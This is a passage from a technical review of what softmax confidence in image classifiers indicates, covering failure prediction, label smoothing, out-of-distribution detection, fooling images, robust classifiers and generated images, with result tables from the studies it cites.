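| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 0.850 | 0.842 | 0.840 | 0.829 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.878 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 0.868 |

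With ordinary training, a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one in 85% to 93% of pairs, far more often than chance. The reply to the argument from temperature scaling is therefore partly right, because within one network, higher confidence does indicate that an answer is more likely to be correct.

But the ranking also depends on the loss. Focal loss made little difference, and for the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 the difference was well within the variation between runs. Label smoothing worsened the ranking most, lowering that network's AUROC from 0.908 to 0.819. The study's other figures imply that the network misclassified about 6% of the images with or without label smoothing. So two networks can evidently learn the same classes about equally well but differ considerably in how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

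On CIFAR-10, a confidence cutoff that kept 95% of a network's correct answers also kept 45% of its wrong answers, for both the ordinary ResNet-110 and the one trained with label smoothing. The network trained with mixup did slightly better, at 41%. The smoothed network's low AUROC must therefore come from wrong answers that rank near the top in confidence.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, extended the tests to methods for detecting unknown classes, including LogitNorm. These methods often harmed failure prediction too, because they lowered confidence on correctly classified images. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues also found that the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones can get worse during training. Their remedy, searching for flat minima (settings of the weights where small changes hardly affect the loss), lowered confidence on wrong answers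 while largely preserving it on right ones.

### Why label smoothing damages the ranking

The effect of label smoothing is puzzling at first, because it softens every target by the same rule. If the network matched its targets perfectly, every confidence would fall but the order would stay the same. Xia and colleagues explain the damage by looking at how the loss pushes on each logit. Compared with cross-entropy, label smoothing adds a downward push on the top logit of

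α × (true probability of the predicted class − 1 / K)

With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the extra push is 0.095 for an answer with a 95% chance of being right and 0.040 for one with a 40% chance. Because a network fits some kinds of image better than others, two images may start with the same confidence but differ in how likely their answers are to be correct. Label smoothing then pushes harder on the one more likely to be correct.

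They trained a ResNet-50 and a small ViT on ImageNet, changing only the amount of smoothing, α, between runs. Smoothing slightly reduced the error when the networks had to classify every image. But when the confidence cutoff was strict enough to keep errors at 1%, the smoothed networks had to reject nearly every image.

Unfamiliar image styles made the problem worse. Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes, then examined the 10% of answers each network was most confident in.

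| Smoothing strength α | Sketches among these answers | Errors on photographs | Errors on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cross-entropy) | 1,148 | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| 0.1 | 1,666 | 2.3% | 17.8% |
| 0.2 | 2,280 | 3.3% | 24.1% |
| 0.3 | 2,362 | 3.8% | 27.4% |

With strong smoothing, twice as many sketches reached the most confident tenth, and the network got more than a quarter of those sketches wrong. Higher confidence still indicated a correct answer, but much less reliably on images the network had learned less well.

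If the explanation is right, wrong answers should also have higher top logits than right answers given with the same confidence. Xia and colleagues found this on held-out photographs for the ResNet-50 trained with label smoothing, but with ordinary cross-entropy training, right and wrong answers had similar top logits. The confidence score does not reflect this difference because softmax gives the same output when every logit rises by the same amount.

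They recovered it by replacing confidence with a different score, the top logit divided by a measure of the size of all the logits together:

score = z_top / (sum over all classes k of |z_k|^p)^(1/p)

Unlike LogitNorm, this calculation takes place after training, with p chosen on held-out images. Suppose p = 2 and two images have the logits 3, −1, −1, −1 and 6.5, 3.5, −5, −5. Both have a confidence of 0.95, but their scores are 0.87 and 0.64. The image with the higher top logit gets the lower score, which is the correction a smoothed network needs.

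The new score largely reversed the damage in the networks trained with label smoothing, without changing any weights. It barely helped those trained with cross-entropy alone, where the top logit added almost no information beyond the confidence. Whether the logits contain more information than the confidence therefore depends on how the network was trained, and a high top logit can even be a sign that the prediction is wrong.

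## Tests with images of things the network never learned

If a confidence score measures how strongly a concept is present, it should be low when the concept is absent. Researchers test this by giving a network images that show none of its classes, such as a picture of a cactus for a network trained only on cats and dogs.

### The standard test and its first results

In these tests, researchers train a network on one dataset, such as CIFAR-10, and then run it on held-out images of the classes it learned and on images from a different source that should show none of those classes.

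The two most important results are the network's average confidence on the unknown images and the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen image of a known class gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unknown image. Some studies also set a confidence cutoff that accepts 95% of the known images and count how many unknown images pass it.

Hendrycks and Gimpel set up this test in 2016. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". Earlier work on deep classifiers had often relied on poor or proprietary data, so Hendrycks and Gimpel reused public datasets. They trained a small fully connected network on MNIST's handwritten digits and Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

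| Known classes | Unknown images | Average confidence on unknown images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | Random noise | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| MNIST | Other handwritten characters | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| MNIST | Printed characters | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| MNIST | Random noise | 0.91 | 0.90 |

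Every AUROC is far above 0.5, so confidence tends to fall when the object is unknown, but often only from a very high level to a fairly high one. The digit network gave handwritten characters from other alphabets an average confidence of 0.86, and the AUROC was 0.96 only because real digits scored even higher. Someone who saw one of these scores without the scores of real digits for comparison would have had little reason to doubt it.

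The network trained on CIFAR-100 was more confident about noise than about the photographs of known classes that it misclassified. Its average confidence was 0.77 on noise and 0.66 on those photographs.

### A ten-class network on unfamiliar images

Hein and colleagues, who proved that ReLU networks become fully confident far from the training data, also measured confidence on ordinary images of things the network had not learned. Their ResNet for CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 0.95 on the CIFAR-10 test images and misclassified 8.9% of them. Its average confidence was 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, although none of its ten classes is a number. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so that average means at least 60% of the house numbers got a confidence above 0.5.

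Random noise got a confidence of 0.83, higher than the 0.76 for photographs of CIFAR-100's classes. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that confidence measures typicality, because CIFAR-100 includes wolves and buses, which look something like CIFAR-10's dogs and trucks, and noise doesn't resemble either.

Hein and colleagues made half of their noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images and the other half from random values, then smoothed them all. They also searched for adjustments to the noise that would raise the network's confidence, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network's average confidence on the adjusted noise was 1.00, and was nearly always higher than its confidence on real photographs of the known classes (AUROC 0.035). The adjusted images still showed nothing that looked like the objects in the training set.

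### Training a network to be unsure about noise

One response is to teach the network that noise belongs to no class. Hein and colleagues tried this in two ways. In the simpler one, CEDA, half of the images in each training step are noise, and the loss on those images is lowest when the network spreads probability evenly over the classes. ACET, described earlier, does the same but first adjusts each noise image to raise the network's confidence. The table gives average confidences for the CIFAR-10 network.

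| Images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Other ImageNet photographs | 0.757 | 0.749 | 0.744 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise adjusted to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

With ten classes, 0.100 is the lowest confidence possible, so both methods solved the problem for plain noise. CEDA did almost nothing for adjusted noise, but ACET solved the problem there too. Confidence on house numbers fell considerably, although neither method used them in training. Confidence on photographs of unfamiliar objects and rooms barely changed.

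The same pattern appeared in a network trained to recognize digits. ACET lowered its average confidence from 0.65 to 0.24 on pictures of clothes, but only from 0.82 to 0.75 on handwritten letters. Training on noise seems to help much more with unknown images that look very different from the known ones than with those that share their visual structure.

Training with ACET instead of ordinary training lowered confidence on house numbers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the error on CIFAR-10 only changed from 8.9% to 8.4%. How well the network had learned its ten classes therefore did not determine its confidence on images outside them.

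Training with real objects instead of noise has a similar limit. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) divided ImageNet classes into known classes, "negative" classes available during training, and unknown classes that appeared only in the test. One of the training losses it tested pushes the network toward even probabilities on the negative classes, much as CEDA does for noise. This loss improved almost all the scoring methods it was combined with. But most methods that handled new images of the negative classes well did poorly on entirely new classes, especially in the harder tests, so low confidence on the negative classes may not extend to other things the network hasn't learned.

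### Why confidence falls at all

Cross-entropy training does not reward low confidence on unknown objects. In a typical textbook diagram, a line separates two clusters of points on a plane, and softmax confidence keeps rising with distance from the line, even where there are no training points. A classifier like this should be useless for detecting unknown inputs.

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, point out that confidence scores do help to detect images of things the network never learned. Unmodified networks reach an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.99 on the usual tests, and methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 0.01 to 0.05. They argue that diagrams suggesting otherwise are misleading because they have only two dimensions, and that training gives deep networks two properties that happen to help with detection.

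One is the arrangement of the classes in the last layer. Each class has a list of weights, which can be pictured as an arrow in the space of features. Under some simplifying assumptions, the loss is lowest when the arrows have equal length and point as far away from each other as possible. With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two arrows is then −1/(K − 1), so three classes have arrows 120 degrees apart. Pearce and colleagues found roughly this arrangement in trained networks, from a LeNet for digits to an EfficientNet for ImageNet. The arrows for related classes, such as breeds of dog, were somewhat closer together than the formula predicts.

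They tested whether the arrangement matters by fixing the last layer's weights in advance and training the rest of the network. The network learned three MNIST digits, and the unknown images were clothes from Fashion MNIST. The AUROC was 0.986 when the last layer's weights were free to train, 0.989 when they were fixed in the ideal arrangement, and between 0.695 and 0.736 when they were fixed in three lopsided arrangements.

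All five networks classified between 99.2% and 99.6% of the digits correctly, so they had learned the digits about equally well. But they differed greatly in whether their confidence dropped for a shirt or a shoe. The task was small, with only three classes, but the experiment changed one thing at a time, unlike most comparisons between networks.

The other property is filtering. Training pushes the layers to keep whatever distinguishes the known classes and to discard the rest. An unknown object usually has fewer of the distinguishing patterns, or has them in combinations that never occurred in training. This resembles the familiarity hypothesis, on which networks detect novelty by the absence of familiar features. Leaving out the constants, the logit for class k is

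z_k = ‖w_k‖ × ‖φ‖ × cos θ_k

where φ is the image's list of features, ‖φ‖ is its length, w_k is the arrow for class k and θ_k is the angle between the two. Weaker features shorten φ, which has the same effect as raising the temperature. An unfamiliar combination points between the arrows instead of along one of them, which lowers the largest cosine.

Pearce and colleagues combine the two properties in a simplified formula, which assumes the ideal arrangement and treats all the losing classes alike:

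confidence = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) × exp(−‖φ‖ × (1/(K − 1) + cos θ_top)))

With ten classes, features of length 5 and a top cosine of 0.9, the confidence is 0.95. Halving the length of the features reduces it to 0.58, while keeping the length at 5 and reducing the cosine to 0.5 gives 0.70. On this account, confidence partly reflects class evidence, because it depends on how strongly the features respond and how well they match the pattern for the class.

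A more exhaustive test used a convolutional network trained on MNIST digits shrunk to 9 by 9 black-and-white pixels. The network then classified about 100 million random patterns. The patterns with the highest confidence for each digit were noisy but contained recognisable traces of digits. This network's high confidence on meaningless inputs was therefore not entirely arbitrary, because those patterns happened to share features with the training images.

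Pearce and colleagues' claim is compatible with Hein and colleagues' theorem because the theorem concerns inputs magnified without limit, while Pearce and colleagues consider only images within the normal pixel range. They also exclude deliberately adjusted inputs, so their claim does not cover the noise with a confidence of 1.00.

### Where the mechanism fails

An AUROC of 0.85 still leaves many unknown images ranked above known ones. Pearce and colleagues attributed the shortfall to two main causes. In extrapolation, the unknown image's features are unlike those of any training image but lie far on one class's side of the decision boundary, where softmax confidence is high. In feature overlap, the network gives the unknown image nearly the same features as some known image, so no score computed from those features can separate the two.

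To estimate the effects of extrapolation and overlap, the study compared a softmax score with a density score. The softmax score was entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, which worked slightly better than confidence. The density score uses a mixture of Gaussian distributions to measure how common an image's features are among the training images. It detects extrapolation, because features far from all the training images are rare, but it can't detect overlap. The study trained a ResNet-18 on each of five datasets and used images from the other four as the unknown images.

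| Known classes | AUROC, softmax entropy | AUROC, density |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.963 | 0.995 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.887 | 0.985 |
| SVHN | 0.909 | 0.932 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.857 | 0.893 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.806 | 0.825 |
| Average | 0.884 | 0.926 |

The average gain of 4.2 points from the first column to the second is their estimate for extrapolation. It also includes cases where known images get low confidence because their classes resemble each other. The remaining 7.4 points are their estimate for feature overlap, which they consider the larger problem.

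Extrapolation accounts for most of the shortfall on the two simple greyscale datasets, but overlap accounts for most of it on the three datasets of colour photographs. The averages do not show this difference. For CIFAR-100, density raised the AUROC by only about 2 points and left 17.5 points of the shortfall unexplained. The estimate of 7.4 points for overlap is better read as an upper limit, because it would also include any error from the Gaussian mixture failing to describe the features.

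Feature overlap matters for interpreting confidence because it produces strong evidence for a class even though the object is absent. The features for that class are active, and the last layer combines them in the normal way.

Pretraining reduced both problems. An EfficientNet pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on satellite images, cancer images, pets, flowers or bean plants detected unknown images with an average AUROC of 0.99 using confidence alone. But this test was easy because the unknown images came from the other four collections, such as photos of cats for a network trained on satellite images. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that detection methods get worse when all the training images come from one narrow domain, such as medical imaging or industrial inspection. The standard tests don't show this because their training sets are varied.

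### OpenMax, the largest logit and distance scores

Since softmax discards the overall level of the logits, a score that keeps it might detect unknown objects better. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) introduced an early attempt, OpenMax, which uses the characteristic pattern that a known object produces across all the logits. For example, a photo of a great white shark should also produce fairly high logits for other sharks and for whales, and very low ones for baseballs.

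OpenMax works in four steps.

1. For each class, average the logits of all the training images that the network classified correctly. This gives the typical pattern for the class.
2. Measure how far those images lie from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution, which describes extreme values, to the largest distances.
3. For a new image, use the fitted distributions to estimate how unusual its logits are for each of its top classes. Reduce those classes' logits accordingly and give the amount removed to a new class called "unknown".
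4. Apply softmax to all the classes, including "unknown". Reject the image if "unknown" wins or if the winning probability is below a cutoff.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Of the 80,000 test images, 50,000 came from the known classes, 15,000 came from categories that ImageNet had dropped, and 15,000 were artificial images designed to get high confidence. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax confidence with the best cutoff. It did poorly on unknown classes similar to known ones, such as another kind of shark, because their logit patterns are also similar.

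A simpler alternative is to use the largest logit. *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) explains that this score is used out of concern that softmax may shrink the differences between known and unknown images. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) call using the largest logit the simplest and most powerful method, but they reduced the false positive rate on ImageNet by a further 6.73% by adding some of the other high logits.

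Distance scores ignore the class weights and compare an image's features with those of the training images. The Mahalanobis score measures the distance to the nearest class average, giving more weight to deviations in directions where the training images vary little. The nearest-neighbour score measures the distance to the most similar training images.

The evidence for alternatives to softmax confidence has long been mixed. *VOLTA* (2026) summarises two comparisons from 2019. In one, the largest logit consistently beat softmax confidence on large, difficult datasets, and in the other, the best method depended on the dataset. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) compared many scores on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. Its "near" unknown images are photographs of other everyday objects, and its "far" ones are digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

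| Score | AUROC, near | AUROC, far |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Largest logit | 0.812 | 0.804 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.805 | 0.809 |
| OpenMax | 0.723 | 0.731 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.681 | 0.742 |

The largest logit outperformed confidence by at most about one point, which is roughly how much results varied between training runs. OpenMax and the Mahalanobis score, which were meant to improve on confidence, performed clearly worse than it did.

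The order reverses on other networks. In *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a VGG-16 and a vision transformer, both pretrained on ImageNet, on CIFAR-100. They measured how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones and known images from unknown ones.

| Network | Score | Right from wrong answers | Known images from scenes | Known images from house numbers |
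|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Confidence | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| VGG-16 | Mahalanobis | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Vision transformer | Confidence | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Vision transformer | Mahalanobis | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

On the VGG-16, the Mahalanobis score was worse than guessing in two of the three tests. On the transformer, it was much better than confidence at detecting scenes but much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A score can evidently be good at telling whether an image resembles the training images and poor at telling whether the network's answer is correct, or the reverse. *CORE* (2026) makes the related point that distance scores mix a signal about confidence with one about membership in the training distribution. It finds that scores based on logits are the most consistent across architectures, and attributes the failures of distance scores partly to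 the difficulty of estimating variation in high-dimensional spaces.

Capelli and colleagues also tested a Mahalanobis score that combines several layers and is set up using examples of unknown images. On the transformer, its AUROC for detecting scenes was 0.99 when the examples were other scenes, but 0.03 when they were house numbers, which means it almost always rated scenes as more familiar than the known images. Like CEDA, the score had adapted to one kind of unknown image.

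### Larger and more accurate networks

Better features help distance scores. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) used DINOv3, a family of vision transformers pretrained without labels, to separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. The Mahalanobis score improved with each increase in model size. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), Mahalanobis-family scores ranked first among 21 scores on six of eight supervised networks. But they led the next best score by only 2.1 points on a ResNet-50 and 2.8 points on the largest DINOv3, and neither a stronger network nor a better score came close to solving the test.

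Confidence has improved less at separating known from unknown images than gains in accuracy might suggest. Li and colleagues trained a large DINOv3 transformer further on ImageNet, where it reached 86.9% accuracy. The AUROC of its confidence was 0.906 for far unknown images and 0.817 for near ones. The second figure means that when a near unknown image was paired with an image of a learned class, the unknown image got the higher confidence about 18% of the time.

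In their comparison of training methods, higher accuracy sometimes came with worse detection. Adding CutMix raised the transformer's accuracy from 86.9% to 87.1% but lowered the AUROC on near images from 0.817 to 0.803. They didn't repeat this experiment, so the differences could be chance, but CutMix also raised accuracy (from 77.3% to 77.8%) and lowered the AUROC (from 0.808 to 0.777) in the CIFAR-100 experiments, which they did repeat. A combination of several other training methods improved both. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) cites earlier large-scale work in which better recognition of known classes went with worse recognition of unknown ones. Learning the known classes better therefore doesn't guarantee lower confidence on images of other things.

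### Unknown images that were not unknown

All these figures assume that the unknown images show none of the known classes. This may not hold for datasets collected for other purposes, since a photograph filed under "street" can contain a bicycle. For their CIFAR-100 tests, Li and colleagues used versions of the benchmarks that had 2,502 overlapping images removed from the near sets and 1,305 from the far sets. Their ImageNet tests included NINCO, a set of 5,879 images that its makers selected by hand.

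When some of the supposedly unknown images show classes the network has learned, a confidence score looks worse than it is, because the test counts correct high confidence on those images as an error. Suppose one in ten of the supposedly unknown images shows a known class, and a perfect detector ranks those images like any other known image. Its AUROC would be 0.95 instead of 1, because only half of the comparisons between those images and the known images would come out in the order the test counts as correct.

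Pretraining can bias the result in the other direction. *ICONIC-444* (2026) used ImageNet photographs as unknown images for networks pretrained on ImageNet. Although the photographs themselves were new, the networks had already seen the kinds of object in them, which may have made the photographs easier to separate from known images. The paper recommends training from scratch or choosing unknown images that are absent from the pretraining data. Finding such images is increasingly difficult for networks that learn from hundreds of millions of images. The paper also found that larger or newer architectures didn't necessarily detect unknown images better, and that false positive rates remained too high for practical use.

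### What a high confidence is worth

Across the tests, confidence usually falls when the object is unknown, even in networks that weren't trained to do this. How reliable confidence is for screening out unknown objects depends on how common they are. For Hein and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network, a confidence cutoff that accepted 95% of the known images also accepted 71.5% of the CIFAR-100 images. If half of the images the network receives are unknown ones like these, 43% of those that pass the cutoff show none of its classes. If only one in a hundred is unknown, fewer than 1% of those that pass are.

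A high confidence score can't establish on its own that a concept is present, because the network can give the same score when the concept is absent. A high score for "dog" is much better evidence of a dog if the image comes from a camera in a boarding kennel than from one on a street, where most of what passes by belongs to no class the network has learned.

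## Tests with generated images

Generated images can test a network on things that nobody has photographed. Some are made by searching for pixels that raise a classifier's score for a chosen class, and they show how high its confidence can go when the object is absent. Others come from a generative model, which has learned to produce pictures like those in its training set. These are usually made without the classifier under test, so they show how confident it is about pictures that look roughly right but aren't photographs.

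### Confident answers about unrecognisable images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used an evolutionary algorithm to search for high-confidence images. The algorithm stores the highest-confidence image so far for each class. It makes random changes to one of these images, and the new image replaces the stored one in any class where it gets a higher confidence.

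Nguyen and colleagues ran the search in two ways. In one, every pixel could change independently, which produced images like television static. In the other, a small network calculated each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns. They hoped the patterned images would be recognisable. The same method had already produced recognisable objects on a website where visitors choose which pictures to breed from. A network trained on ImageNet often gave those pictures labels close to the visitors' own.

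| Network | Images | Rounds of evolution | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, trained on MNIST | Static | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet, trained on MNIST | Patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet, trained on ImageNet | Static | 20,000 | 21.6% |
| AlexNet, trained on ImageNet | Patterns | 5,000 | 88.1% |

The LeNet misclassified 0.94% of real test digits, so by the usual measure it had learned the digits very well. Yet its confidence was still close to 100% on images that look nothing like handwriting. AlexNet's median confidence on patterned images was similar to its confidence on natural photographs. The median was much lower on static images, but for 45 of the 1,000 classes the search found a static image that AlexNet classified with at least 99% confidence.

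The low median for static, 21.6%, partly reflects the search method and is not an upper limit on AlexNet's confidence in meaningless images. Nguyen and colleagues also tried gradient ascent, which calculates how each pixel affects the output for a class and changes all the pixels to raise that output. This gave mostly unrecognisable images with a confidence of 99.99%.

### Features that tell classes apart

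Nguyen and colleagues explain these results by arguing that a classifier only has to learn the features that separate starfish pictures from those of 999 other classes, not everything that makes up a starfish. The image that evolved for "starfish" had the orange of the animal and the blue of water, the one for "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the one for "remote control" had a grid of buttons. People would not name the object unprompted, but once they know the label, they can often recognize features of the object in the image.

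A classifier divides the whole space of possible images among its classes, and real photographs of starfish fill only a tiny part of the region labelled "starfish". An image deep inside that region gets high confidence even if it is far from any real photograph. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a model could discount such answers if it also estimated how probable the image itself is, the quantity that cancels in Bayes' rule.

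Many of the patterned images repeated one element. To test whether the repetition mattered, Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand. Confidence dropped slightly in many images, so the extra copies had been raising it. They conclude that the networks learn small and medium-sized features more than the overall structure of objects. A network that had learned the structure should become less confident when an image shows more buttons or fox ears than a real object would have. Because the drops were small, this is suggestive evidence at best, but it fits the class-evidence reading of confidence, on which the network adds up signs of a class whether or not they form an object.

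The search was less successful for dogs and cats, which take up about 130 of the ImageNet classes. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations, which may both be true. One is that the network was trained on far more images of dogs and cats than of most other things, so it is less overfitted to them and harder to fool. The other is competition between similar classes. An image that raised all 130 logits equally could not get more than 1/130, or 0.8%, confidence for any of them. To reach 90% for Japanese spaniel, its logit would have to be about 7 higher than the other 129.

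If the scores are low because the network is harder to fool, they are a sign that it has learned dogs well. If they are low because the breeds compete, the image may contain plenty of evidence for "dog" that the scores don't reflect. Adding up the outputs for all the breeds would help to decide between these explanations, because a high total would point to competition.

Images evolved to fool one network often fooled another. Two ImageNet networks with the same design but different starting weights gave the same label, out of 1,000 possible labels, to 64% of the images. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, two convolutional networks with different designs, agreed on about 19%. The images must therefore contain features that separately trained networks associate with the same class. But when the two networks with the same design agreed, the one used to evolve the images gave the higher confidence 97% of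 the time, so part of the score was specific to that network.

Nguyen and colleagues then retrained the networks with an extra class for fooling images. This did not help the digit network. After 15 rounds, when fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, evolution still produced new ones that it classified with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, the median confidence for newly evolved patterns fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, while the error rate on photographs stayed about the same. The retrained network had apparently learned the general look of such patterns. It also assigned 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the breeding website to the fooling class, so its lower confidence did not come from detecting that the object was missing.

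### Logits beyond those of any photograph

A search for high confidence can succeed without adding any evidence for the class. The blog post *Classifiers as generators* shows why by writing the cross-entropy loss for class k in terms of the logits:

loss = −z_k + log(exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

The search can lower this loss by raising the logit for class k or by lowering the others. In the teapot example, with logits of 5, 2 and 1, lowering the logits for "mug" and "soap dispenser" to −3 raises the confidence from 0.94 to 0.999 while the logit for "teapot" stays at 5. In the post, an image optimised this way for the digit 0 did not look like a zero, although the classifier labelled it one with 99.9% certainty. Changing the sign of the second term, so that the search favours high logits overall, gave a "somewhat recognizable zero".

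That test used one digit and one classifier, and according to the post, the method works well only for networks whose outputs change smoothly with the input. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* shows that high logits do not generally make an image realistic. Ozbulak and colleagues altered a photograph of an arctic fox until a ResNet-50 labelled it "radio" with a confidence of 1, then kept altering the image. Three versions, all with that same confidence, had top logits of about 100, 500 and 4,000.

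Across the whole ImageNet validation set, the highest logit for any class was about 52, and the highest for "radio" was about 23. If the logit measured how strongly a radio is present, a radio would be more than 170 times as strongly present in the altered fox image as in the photograph with the highest radio logit. The network's features for radios may well have been extremely active, but as with the scaled-up noise in Hein and colleagues' experiments, that activity does not show whether the picture contains a radio.

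Confidence can also be low when the logits are very large. Ozbulak and colleagues took a photograph of an apple that the network had labelled correctly with a confidence of 0.95, and altered it to raise the logits of two classes together. The altered versions had higher logits than the original but lower confidence. If two logits are 1,000.4 and 1,000, for instance, and all the others are much lower, the confidence is only 0.6.

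Ozbulak and colleagues tested whether confidence shows how strong an adversarial example is, measuring strength by how often images made against one network also fooled another. They made about 2,000 such images with a VGG-16 and tested them on a ResNet-50. When the search aimed at one class, the VGG-16's confidence jumped to 100% almost at once and couldn't rise further, although later versions fooled the ResNet more often. When the search aimed at two classes, the confidence stayed near 60% while the images became steadily more effective. The logits were sometimes a better guide. The researchers also suggest using them as a first check, since a logit far above the range of natural photographs is a good reason to distrust the image.

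### Classifiers whose optimised images resemble the class

The same kind of search produces recognisable objects for robust classifiers, meaning those for which small deliberate changes to an image seldom change the answer. Adversarial training is the usual way to make a classifier robust. An algorithm alters each training image slightly, within a fixed limit, to make the network's loss as high as possible, and the network learns to label the altered image correctly.

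Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, describe how maximising a class score of an ordinary convolutional network generally gives a grainy version of the starting image, while doing the same with an adversarially trained network gives an image that closely resembles the class. They found the same effect with randomised smoothing, so it isn't specific to adversarial training. Randomised smoothing makes a classifier robust by adding random noise to many copies of an image and taking the most common answer.

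Images made with robust classifiers resemble the intended class closely enough to be useful. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar et al., 2019) used one robust classifier per dataset to generate new images, fill in missing parts of images and sharpen blurry ones, all by maximising the classifier's class scores. Researchers have also used robust classifiers to steer other image generators. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) compared ordinary and robust classifiers in this role, starting from the same random noise and class label, and got better images with the robust one.

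*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), which trains robust classifiers for a similar purpose, points to a reason for the difference. A classifier's gradients describe how its scores respond to small changes in each pixel. Srinivas and Fleuret showed in 2021 that an ordinary classifier's gradients can be altered arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy or cross-entropy loss. For example, adding the same image-dependent amount to every logit changes the logits' gradients but not the softmax outputs. Ordinary training therefore doesn't favour one set of gradients over the other, whereas adversarial training does, because it uses the gradients to find image changes that cause mistakes and then penalises the network for those mistakes.

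If the changes that raise a network's score for "cat" also make a picture look more like a cat to people, then the network bases that score at least partly on features people would recognise. In that respect, its confidence is more closely tied to the concept. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) found that robust networks tend to be less overconfident than ordinary ones, and that a confidence cutoff can reject many of their mistakes on both ordinary and adversarial images.

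However, the same study found that robust networks seem to overfit to the kind of attack used in their training, so their performance against other attacks is doubtful. Hein and colleagues' theorem also still applies to adversarially trained ReLU networks, so their confidence approaches 1 on inputs far enough from the training images. Nor do recognisable optimised images guarantee robustness. *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) cites a 2020 study by Aggarwal and colleagues in which training against a weak attack produced such images but little or no protection.

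Robustness and perceptually aligned gradients are nevertheless related. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) trained classifiers directly to have gradients that match human perception, which made them considerably more robust. None of this shows that a robust network gives higher confidence to better examples of a class. A search that starts from noise and ends with a cat shows which changes to an image raise the network's confidence that it shows a cat, but testing whether that confidence ranks photographs of real cats correctly requires human ratings.

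### Generated images and photographs compared

Images from generative models are not made to raise a particular classifier's score, so they give a fairer comparison with photographs. The two main kinds of generator are generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models. A GAN trains one network to make images and another to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, then turns pure noise into a new picture step by step. Text-to-image models, most of which use diffusion, generate pictures from a written description called a prompt.

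Studies that compare real and generated images mostly report accuracy instead of confidence, and networks were more accurate on generated images in some studies and less accurate in others. Beerens, Higham and Higham (2024), in *Deceptive Diffusion*, trained a diffusion model on MNIST and had a small convolutional network classify the digits it produced. Borji (2022), in *How good are deep models in understanding the generated images?*, tested ten ImageNet networks on 1,862 pictures made by the text-to-image models DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-D*, used Stable Diffusion, another text-to-image model, to generate everyday objects in unusual settings, such as a bench in a swimming pool, or with unusual textures and materials. *The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025) tested a VGG-16 on real and synthetic images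 of cats and dogs, and counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the top three.

| Classifier | Generated images | Correct on generated images | Correct on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | Diffusion digits | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| CLIP | Stable Diffusion, unusual backgrounds, all images | 95.8% | 74.6% |
| ResNeXt-101, the best of ten | DALL-E 2 and Midjourney | about 60% | 85.4% |
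| VGG-16 | Synthetic cats and dogs | 14.7% | 83.4% |
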